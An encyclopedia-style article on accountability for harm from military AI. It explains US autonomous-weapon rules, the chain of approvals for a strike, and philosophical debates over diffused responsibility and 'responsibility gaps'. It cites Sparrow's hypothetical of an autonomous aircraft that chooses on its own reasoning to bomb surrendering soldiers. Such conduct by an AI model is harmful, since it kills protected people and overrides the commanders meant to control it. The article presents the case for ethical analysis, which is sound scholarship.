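# Bureaucratic authorization and responsibility for harm from military AI

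## How military AI and the strikes it supports are approved

Authorization is official permission for an act, given by someone the organization has empowered to give it. Armed forces that use artificial intelligence (AI) give this permission repeatedly. Engineers and lawyers clear a new system, senior officials allow it into service, and then analysts, lawyers and commanders approve each strike it supports. The offices that must sign off in turn form an approval chain. When a strike kills the wrong people, it is often hard to say which of the signers should answer for it, and in many cases none of them does. Scholars, soldiers and lawyers disagree about why. Some point to the way large organizations divide up work, and some to the machine's part in the choice. Others think the answer is clear, because the commander who approved the strike is responsible for it.

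### Weapons that choose and software that advises

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the American policy better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons exist, and Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026) describes their use in a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A group of drones flew beyond their operators' control and used software to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter.

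The directive has two related categories. An operator-supervised weapon picks its own targets while a human watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it can steer itself to them. Often the same hardware can fall into different categories depending on its orders. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can find and track targets by itself. According to Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Without that step, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon.

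A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or assesses targets for a human who makes the decision. The weapon then used may be an ordinary guided bomb. One such system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which every US regional command was already using in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces in the war with Iran had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic.

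### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

A person can cause deaths in a strike without being to blame for them, a distinction that ordinary speech blurs. Suppose a missile destroys a warehouse in which families are sheltering. The crew that launched it and the analyst who earlier listed the warehouse as an arms depot both caused the deaths. Whether either is to blame depends on what each knew or should have known. The crew may be blameless if it received only coordinates, but the analyst is probably to blame if they ignored photographs from the previous week.

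Legal liability does not always match blame. A court can punish only what the law makes an offence, so a careless mistake can be blameworthy without being a crime. A state may also owe compensation even if none of its soldiers committed an offence.

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Even a blameless commander can be accountable in this sense, and a guilty one can avoid it if nobody with power asks for an explanation. Responsibility means being the person or body that can rightly be blamed for an outcome or made to repair the harm. A signature on a form proves authorization, but it is at most evidence about accountability or responsibility.

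### Clearing the weapon

In the United States, weapons with autonomous functions go through testing and a legal review, and some then need approval from three senior officials.

Under the directive's testing standard, a weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Testers who sign off certify how the weapon performed in trials, and they assume that those trials resemble the war to come. Their approval also allows for some mistakes, since the directive requires only that the risk of unintended engagements fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

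The legal check is called a weapons review. A lawyer who signs one certifies that forces can use the weapon as its makers intend without breaking the law of war. The lawyer relies on the testers for the facts about how the weapon behaves and gives no opinion on any particular target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to review every new weapon. The United States never ratified the protocol and conducts reviews under its own rules.

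Senior officials then review the weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and all three must approve it. Fielding means any operational use, so a prototype used in operations also needs the second review.

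At the first review, the officials mostly check designs and plans. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second review, they check results. Training and controls must have proved adequate, engineers must be able to reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and the full legal review must be complete. The three officials certify that other people have done this work, but they do no testing themselves. They take the quality of the work on trust, advised by a working group of staff from the interested offices.

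The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is deliberately vague because, according to a 2018 US government paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. The primer adds that judgment does not mean manual control and that, contrary to many news reports, American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. A commander who decides when, where and why to release a swarm of drones may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires.

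Many systems never reach the three officials. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at objects;
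- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

When the review is required, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the four officials who take part in it requests a waiver. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

The first exemption matters most because it depends on what counts as a target that a human has selected. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but the directive's glossary rules out a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a case that the glossary does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the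 drones then find and attack them one by one, it is unclear whether a human has still selected those targets, and whether the commander who approved the original package is responsible for what the swarm does.

Senior officials must also verify that weapons using AI are consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which is itself unfinished. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. The GAO also surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment,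 according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show that anyone signed a false statement. Outsiders would have difficulty checking, because the Pentagon has declined to name the weapons that go through the senior review, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports.

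Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its weapons reviews are a treaty duty, and lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre for doctrine carry them out. Its policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, covers AI across the whole of defence, including advisory software, and has each part of the organization appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. American policy instead reserves approval of a few weapons for three senior officials. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", within a broader commitment to "meaningful human control". Meaningful human control requires that a human understand and be able to direct a use of force, not merely approve it. The British text defines it through "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves officials about as much room as the American phrase "appropriate levels" does,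 although "meaningful human control" sounds stricter.

### Clearing the strike

Approving a weapon for service does not determine whom it may be fired at. Targets go through a second chain of approvals, which the US Joint Chiefs set out in a series of manuals. The manual on target development alone is 230 pages long. It warns, in bold type, that a lack of "due diligence" at this stage can in extreme cases cause strategic damage to the United States and its allies (Aftergood 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

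In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional interactive story by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, an army's algorithms scan satellite images of an enemy town and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. At one of them, unmarked trucks come and go from a disused community centre. To illustrate the approval steps, suppose that American forces consider this site as a possible target.

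During target development, analysts assemble a file that records what the building is, exactly where it stands, what it does for the enemy and what destroying it would achieve. The analyst who submits the file certifies that the evidence supports this description, but relies on the sensors, the existing database entries and, in this case, the software that flagged the trucks without checking them. Mislabelled data at this stage can make any later work that relies on it wrong.

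During vetting, other intelligence staff check the file for accuracy against their own databases. Targeting staff then validate the target, confirming that it serves the commander's objectives and falls within the law and the rules of engagement. They also compare it with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, places of worship and schools (like the one struck at Minab, Iran, in 2026). Those who sign certify that the file agrees with the records, which they trust to be current. A no-strike list protects only the places that someone has entered on it. If a community centre reopened last month and nobody updated the database, every office that consults the database will confirm the error.

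Specialists prepare a collateral damage estimate, which predicts the harm to civilians and civilian buildings from a given weapon at a given time of day. If the figure is too high, they may propose a smaller bomb, a different fuse or a strike at night. They then sign to certify either that the expected harm is within a stated limit or that a more senior commander has to decide. But the estimate assumes that the target has been correctly identified. If a community centre has been mistaken for a military target, the figure for a precise bomb and empty streets will be low, however many people are inside for a class that isn't in the target file.

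A military lawyer advises the commander on whether the building is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The lawyer applies the rules to facts from the earlier steps, and the commander can reject the advice.

The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the power, approves a strike after deciding from the information presented that it is lawful and worth carrying out. People usually mean this approval when they say that a human made the decision. The commander can question any of the information but rarely has an independent source of facts about the target.

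At the execution stage, the crew certifies that it struck its assigned point. Crews must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A pilot with a good camera might see children at the target, but a crew that launches a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away would not.

Between vetting and the crew's arrival, officials can approve a strike without adding any evidence about what the building is. They judge whether the strike would be lawful, proportionate and useful, but they rely on the file's description of the building. For targets that appear suddenly, staff go through the same checks in minutes.

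Decision-support software enters mainly at the first two steps, which supply the facts, and Directive 3000.09 barely covers it there. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If an officer accepts the software's suggested target, a human has formally selected it, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous at most and no senior review is needed, whether the officer studied the suggestion for a day or for ten seconds. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the software that links sensors, target selection and strike as a weapon system in its own right. Some members of Congress want to extend the directive to target selection.

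### The rules in late 2026

The United States was revising its rules throughout 2026, mainly to move faster. In January the Pentagon, also called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memo that promised an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained in a speech that month that the department worked on committee cycles of months and years. Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what its makers intend. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the department also moved to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In November Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled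 counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, required a review every year after that, and provided for a classified annex. The update must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads also "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations on free speech, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but this does not settle who answers for a bad strike. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if a rushed revision shortened testing or limited human judgment.

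The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no public sign of a new directive had emerged by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plans for a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems but does not mention a new directive. This is weak evidence that none was issued, since the Pentagon has to tell the congressional defence committees about a change within 30 days but need not tell the public. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest whose contents are publicly known, and it may or may not still be in force.

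The approval process for strikes may have changed more than the one for the AI itself. In June Bloomberg reported on a revised version of the US military's targeting doctrine, which officials had approved in April without announcing it. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, relays the report and describes a commander who no longer approves each engagement in advance. The commander supervises the AI's target recommendations, watches for civilians and can veto a strike, sometimes with only seconds to do so. This is a second-hand summary of an unreleased text, and it is hard to square with military leaders' assurances that humans will go on making the final decision to strike. If the summary is right, a strike would go ahead unless the commander stopped it, and there might be no signed approval to examine afterwards.

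## The view that organizations spread responsibility until no one holds it

When officials sign off on a strike, there are usually many signatures. Some political theorists and sociologists argue that each office added to a decision shrinks every official's part in it, until no one's part is large enough to make them responsible for a wrongful strike. On this view, the problem existed before AI, because a ministry without computers could also kill people without anyone being responsible, and software only adds more contributors to the decision.

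### Rule by nobody

In *Reflections on Violence*, a 1969 essay in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as the newest form of rule by some people over others. One person rules in a monarchy and a few rule in an oligarchy, but in a bureaucracy an "intricate system of bureaux" governs. Arendt called this "rule by Nobody" and, later in the essay, "a tyranny without a tyrant". She thought it the most tyrannical form of all, if tyranny means government that never has to explain itself, because "there is no one left who could even be asked to answer".

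Arendt made her point about bureaucracy while explaining why students were rebelling in the 1960s, and she asserted it more than she argued for it. Her point is also mainly about accountability rather than blame.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. This difficulty is known as the problem of many hands. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame the official at the top (hierarchical responsibility) or the whole group (collective responsibility). The official at the top may have known nothing about the mistake, and blaming the whole group treats a careless analyst the same as the colleague who objected.

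Someone is normally to blame for a harm only if they knew enough to foresee it and had enough power to prevent it. An approval chain divides that knowledge and power among different people. An analyst knows the building but not which bomb will hit it, and the weapons specialist who knows the bomb has never studied the building. The commander can stop the strike but knows mainly what the other two wrote down.

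Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, extended the problem from governments to companies and other large organizations in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). He described a paradox of sharing, in which the more people share responsibility for an act, the less each seems to carry. In a passage quoted in *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021), Bovens wrote that a conscious human act can turn, inside a complex organization, into "a sort of 'act of God'". The victims get no compensation and have no one to punish.

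### How officials come to take part

Dividing work among many officials would matter less if each one asked what the whole chain was about to do. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman tried to explain why they don't. He argued that ordinary office methods allowed people who were not sadists to help with mass murder.

Bauman's explanation begins with the division of labour, which splits a killing into tasks that look harmless by themselves, such as drawing up a railway timetable. Officials then judge their work by technical standards, such as whether the timetable is accurate and the trains run on time, regardless of who is on them. Distance makes this easier, because the officials never meet the victims and know them only as entries on a form. Finally, each official can point to someone else who gave the order or carried it out, so responsibility settles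 on no one.

A specialist who estimates civilian harm could be in a similar position without wishing anyone dead. If a different fuse cuts the predicted deaths from twelve to four, the specialist has done the job well and perhaps saved lives. Another office decides whether the building should be a target at all. But distance can't fully explain even Bauman's own case, the Holocaust, since German units shot well over a million Jews at close range.

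In *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), the social psychologists Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton drew on the close-range massacre at My Lai in Vietnam to describe three processes that weaken people's usual resistance to killing. The first is authorization. Once a legitimate superior has ordered or permitted an act, subordinates stop seeing it as their own choice and ask only whether they are doing their duty, much as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Routinization then breaks the act into repeated steps, which leaves few occasions for moral questions and gives people details to concentrate on. Dehumanization leads people to see the victims as a category rather than as individuals, which weakens any reluctance that remains.

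Each of these is easy to find in targeting. An officer who receives a validated target has an authorization. A force that strikes a new target every three minutes or so, as American forces did over four days of the war with Iran, can hardly avoid routine. A collateral damage estimate represents the people in a building as a number. But Bauman, Kelman and Hamilton were explaining how people come to feel and behave, and someone who feels no responsibility for a death can still be responsible for it.

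### What computers add

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the argument to computing in 1996, when she listed four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, updates that list for machine learning.

The first barrier is the problem of many hands. Several teams write a program, usually on top of other companies' code, and it runs on another supplier's hardware. Machine learning adds more people, who choose the data, define the task, train the model, pick the best version and monitor it in use. Often they start from a model that another company has trained. If a targeting tool labels a school as a barracks, the fault could lie with any of these people or with several at once. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such faults as a technical problem that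 engineers can work on, not as impossible in principle.

Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. This was a fairly transparent excuse in 1996, but it is more plausible for machine learning, where some errors are statistically certain. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time. Its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%. Someone who fielded a targeting system could say the same about a house bombed by mistake, especially since Directive 3000.09 tolerates some mistakes.

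People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Once they find that the software was wrong, they stop looking for the person who chose it, tested it badly or relied on it too much. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which companies keep the rights to their software and the profits from it but use licence terms to disclaim liability for the damage it causes.

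Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, noticed that someone often does get blamed. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a startled crew had to fly by hand. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the design that had put them in that position. An essay on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that operators lose out even without an accident, because they quietly correct the machine's errors and the machine gets the credit for being reliable.

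Elish's account complicates the view that responsibility disappears. After a single strike, the many people who designed and approved the system may each receive little blame, while much more falls on the last person to handle it, whom Elish describes as a "moral crumple zone." If responsibility only spreads out, an inquiry should end with no one punished, whereas a crumple zone should lead to the punishment of someone junior.

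Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, treats accountability as a matter of degree. The "accountability surface" is the degree to which an armed force can hold people accountable for undue harm, and it can shrink without disappearing. For example, a force might punish the wrong person, or let the right one off with a stern talk. Holland Michel expects automation to shrink it because an error at one stage can carry through to later ones. If software wrongly detects something during analysis, planners may give the target a military value it doesn't have, and others may then assign aircraft to attack it. If nobody along the way could have spotted the original error, neither could the person who approves the strike. Holland Michel also describes military accountability as badly flawed before AI arrived, which fits the view that organizations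 are the source of the problem.

Arendt expected automation to have a different effect. She wrote that even a despot needs other people's support to use violence, but that robot soldiers might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button. That would be rule by somebody, and in principle it would be easy to say who was responsible.

### A strike that every reviewer would reject

The claim that no one holds responsibility could mean only that investigators have trouble finding the responsible person. Some philosophers go further and argue that there may be no such person. Philip Pettit argued for this in 2007 with an example in which workers vote on whether to take a pay cut to buy a safety device. The same puzzle arises for a military strike.

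Suppose three reviewers vote separately on three conditions for a strike, which goes ahead if each condition gets a majority. Reviewer A doubts that the building is military, B thinks the data are out of date, and C expects too many civilian deaths.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target military? | No | Yes | Yes | Passes 2 to 1 |
| Are the data current? | Yes | No | Yes | Passes 2 to 1 |
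| Is the civilian harm proportionate? | Yes | Yes | No | Passes 2 to 1 |
| Approve the strike? (not put to a vote) | No | No | No | Strike goes ahead |

Each condition for the strike passes by two votes to one, so the strike goes ahead although all three reviewers think it shouldn't. If it kills forty people in a school, each reviewer can truthfully tell an inquiry that they were against the strike. Pettit concluded from his own version of this case that only the group is to blame.

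In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) tested that conclusion with an exact definition. A person is responsible for an outcome if they chose autonomously, their conduct was a causal factor in it, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A responsibility void is an outcome for which nobody in the group meets all three conditions.

Assuming the reviewers chose freely, their conduct was a causal factor if it was a necessary part of some set of actual events that was enough to produce the strike. Only A and C voted "yes" on the data, so without A's vote that condition would have failed and there would have been no strike. The same is true of every other "yes" in the table, so each reviewer could have stopped the strike alone by changing one vote.

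Responsibility then depends on whether it was reasonable to change that vote, since A would have had to deny that the data were current while believing that they were. If reviewers may vote insincerely, all three had an acceptable alternative and are responsible. If they must answer honestly, none of them had one, and there is a responsibility void. Braham and van Hees think insincere voting is often acceptable, but they are more hesitant when the voters are experts judging facts. Reviewers of a strike are experts of this kind, so Pettit's conclusion is most plausible here.

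There are still two ways to escape the void. First, Frank Hindriks, whom Braham and van Hees cite, argues that telling the truth is always an acceptable option, so we can blame people for their factual mistakes. If the building was a school, B and C answered the first question wrong and could have answered it right. Whether they are to blame depends on whether they should have known better. Second, A got that question right but may have had an option that wasn't on the ballot, which was to tell the commander honestly, "I would not approve this strike." The void remains only if the reviewers must vote honestly, have no other way to object, and can't predict how the vote will turn out.

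Duijf and Van De Putte show that other voting rules can produce voids even when insincere voting is allowed. They prove that this can't happen if a "yes" on a given condition always pushes the decision in the same direction, as it does in the strike vote. But suppose, to adapt their example of a hiring committee, that a target is approved if all three conditions pass, dropped if none does, and referred for further study otherwise. An extra "yes" might then cause a referral or prevent one, depending on the other votes. No way of voting is reliably better for avoiding a referral, so nobody is responsible for one, even if the delay leads to deaths. Duijf and Van De Putte assume that voters have no idea how the others will vote, which would rarely be true of colleagues who share an office.

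### When each office certifies one item

In most approval chains, each office certifies one item and takes the rest as given, rather than voting with the others and letting the majority decide. Suppose that an intelligence office certifies that a disused community centre is now an arms depot, a data office certifies that the file is current, and a third office certifies that the expected civilian harm is proportionate. The strike needs all three signatures. But the centre reopened last month, and the bomb kills a class of children.

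Each signature was necessary, so each office was a causal factor, and any of them could have refused to sign. Unlike the three voters, nobody here had any doubts. Each office believed the strike was right because it trusted the other two, and refusing would have seemed reasonable only to someone with a reason for suspicion. If each office's trust was justified, the result is what Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), call an epistemic void, where everyone acts on a belief that is false but justified. They had earlier dismissed such cases as too peculiar to worry about in committees, but in the 2018 paper they concede that this is not very convincing outside committees. An approval chain is a good example of why, since its purpose is to let each office rely on the others.

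The void disappears if even one office's trust is unjustified. Suppose the data office checked only the date of the file's last edit and ignored a recent photograph of children in the yard. It had a reasonable alternative, so it bears responsibility, though mainly for letting an old record through. If the third office also skipped a step, it is responsible for a bad estimate. Braham and van Hees use the term fragmentation for cases where different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. To the children's parents, this may feel much like a void, because they can find someone responsible for the old record but perhaps no one responsible for the deaths.

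Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of procedures, no design can rule out both voids and fragmentation unless one person has the power to force any outcome. Without such a person, some combination of choices leads to one problem or the other, but the proof does not establish how often, and the features of the outcome that no one is responsible for could be trivial. A commander who can overrule every office but has a false file is not the person the theorem requires, because Braham and van Hees assume that decision-makers know the situation they are deciding about.

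### Thompson's reply

Thompson, who named the problem of many hands, argued in 1980 that individuals can still be held responsible and should be judged by what they caused, what they knew and what they could have done. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) restates this argument and reviews the excuses that officials tend to offer.

One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Any replacement could say the same, so if the excuse worked for anyone, it would work for everyone. Another is "I didn't know," which Thompson accepts only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials can be responsible for an error they didn't foresee if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely. When officials say "I had no choice," they usually mean that they disliked all their options, and the question is which options they really had.

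Each of the three voters knew of a serious reason against the strike. Under these criteria, each is responsible for keeping quiet while it went ahead, unless the rules or a lack of time made it impossible to speak up. Whoever wrote the voting rule may also be responsible, if they could have foreseen that it might lead to the approval of a strike that everyone opposed.

Thompson's criteria are harder to apply to the three offices. Out-of-date records are a familiar problem, so an intelligence officer who knows that the database runs months behind isn't excused because the file was marked "current", though a newcomer whose superiors promised weekly updates might be. The harm specialist may have had ten minutes and no new photographs, but could still have written "occupancy not verified" on the estimate. Under Thompson's criteria, then, at least one person is responsible in most realistic versions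 of the case. For no one to be responsible, every office must have had good reason to trust the others, and nobody in charge can have had reason to think the system unreliable.

But Thompson admits that even after we have blamed every individual as far as is fair, the harm can be far greater than all their faults combined. No skipped check seems equal to the death of a class of children. He would therefore also examine the organization's design and blame officials who knew it was defective and had the power to fix it. Since many people usually contributed to the design as well, he would appoint specific monitors to watch for defects from now on, so that someone identifiable can be held responsible next time. He notes the irony of addressing a problem of too many hands by adding more. The monitors would have to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know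 an organization best tend to be its own members.

Even people who are responsible in Thompson's sense may never have to explain themselves. Bovens, in later work that Cooper and colleagues draw on, uses the word "forum" for a body that can make them do so, such as an oversight committee. A forum may also choose not to blame anyone. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and deliberately blamed none of them. According to Thompson, one of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". The commissioners had political reasons not to name culprits, whether or not there were any. If an inquiry into a strike names no culprit, that alone is poor evidence that nobody was responsible.

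## The view that autonomous machines create the gap

By Thompson's criteria, someone is usually responsible for a wrongful strike, because people made the decisions that led to it. Some philosophers argue that this stops being true once a machine chooses the target. They call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one meets the criteria. In their view, better records and fewer signatures would not close the gap, because no human chose the target.

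### Machines that go on learning

The term dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody responsible for what a learning machine does. Most of his examples are civilian. He started from the idea that it is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.

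With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has this control. The maker specifies what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as specified takes over responsibility for the results. For example, you are responsible if you burn down your house with a candle, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour changes after the maker hands it over. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The maker might be able to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait.

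Matthias thinks programmers have gradually lost control. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and fix any mistake in it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it on examples. If it also keeps learning in use, it will soon differ from the machine they tested.

In some military systems, engineers stop the network from learning before they field it. The makers still can't interpret the numbers inside the network, but the weapon they field is the same one they tested. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) makes a similar point about weapons that can't update themselves during a mission.

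Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning of the dangers, but he calls this a different point. For weapons it may be the main point, since the obvious people to blame are those who decided to use an unpredictable machine at all. Matthias thought society had little choice but to use such machines, because simpler ones couldn't do the same work. This is more plausible for medical diagnosis or planetary exploration than for weapons, which an army can usually choose not to use.

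### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes a pilotless aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its software correctly identifies the men as surrendering and attacks them for a reason, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when there is no pilot.

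His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a kind of weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target and the commander did not control that choice.
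4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow argues that respect for the dead requires someone to be responsible for killing them. In his view, an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths happened. He allows for accidents, so a weapon fails his test only if it typically leaves no one to hold responsible.

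The claim that the machine cannot be held responsible is fairly secure. Sparrow thinks that punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and that we would owe amends for this suffering if we had punished the wrong party. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about the commander. Armies already hold an officer responsible for ordering an artillery barrage, even if some shells land off target. Sparrow accepts that the officer is also responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable, and he thought this covered the weapons of 2007. It would also seem to cover the Russian drone that miscalculated its path and killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. So he needs a machine's choice to be more than an event nobody could predict. He says that an autonomous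 weapon *could* attack a different target, in a sense that "must remain somewhat mysterious", but the rest of the argument depends on that sense, so it needs a fuller explanation.

Sparrow supports the claim by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so their commander doesn't fully control them, yet they are too young to bear the blame for what they do. He expects autonomous weapons, too, to act outside their commander's full control without being able to bear blame. But few people would excuse an officer who gave a ten-year-old a rifle and sent the child into a village, and many would hold the officer responsible for every villager the child shot.

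Sparrow objects to simply insisting that the officer take the blame, because this would punish people for things they couldn't control, much as Elish's moral crumple zone does. He concludes that these weapons are unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer held responsible for the deaths.

### From an argument to a campaign

In 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made this reasoning into a legal argument in the report *Mind the Gap*. According to Human Rights Watch's announcement, *Killer Robots Accountability Gap* (2015), programmers, manufacturers and military personnel "could all escape liability" for unlawful deaths. This lack of accountability would mean no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims, according to Harvard Law School's summary. The report called for a ban on the weapons before they were developed further (Common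 Dreams 2015).

Sparrow argued that no human deserves the blame, whereas Human Rights Watch argued that courts would have trouble holding the humans involved liable. The legal claim is easier to defend, but it supports a ban less strongly, since a legislature could change the law on liability instead. Human Rights Watch also gave other reasons for a ban, including the argument that machines that kill by themselves offend against humanity and the public conscience.

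By 2026 Human Rights Watch was asking for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In its statement to UN talks on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged governments to adopt the draft text before them, which requires oversight by a "responsible chain of command" and limits on the targets, area, duration and number of attacks. She also wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, but said that this could wait until treaty negotiations. Russia blocked the start of negotiations in November, and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

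### Control over the decision to deploy

In 2019, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied to the claim about the commander, arguing that commanders do have the control that responsibility requires because they decide whether to deploy the weapon. In one of his examples, a killer leaves it to chance which of two people will die. The killer doesn't control who dies, but is still responsible for the death.

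Suppose a commander releases 200 drones, each with a 1 in 200 chance of attacking civilians by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. With 1,000 drones it is over 99%. (Drones with the same software will probably make the same mistakes, so wrongful attacks might be rarer than this but come in clusters.) Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because people can't predict what a particular lift will do from how most lifts perform. But the commander could prevent the deaths by keeping all the drones on the ground, without knowing which one would go wrong.

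Himmelreich's reply applies only if the commander could have avoided the risk by holding the weapon back. Himmelreich also deliberately leaves out what the commander knew. If testers had assured the commander that the error rate was one in a million, the commander would have had just as much control over the launch but a much better excuse. Matthias required both knowledge and freedom to choose, and Himmelreich's reply addresses only the freedom to choose.

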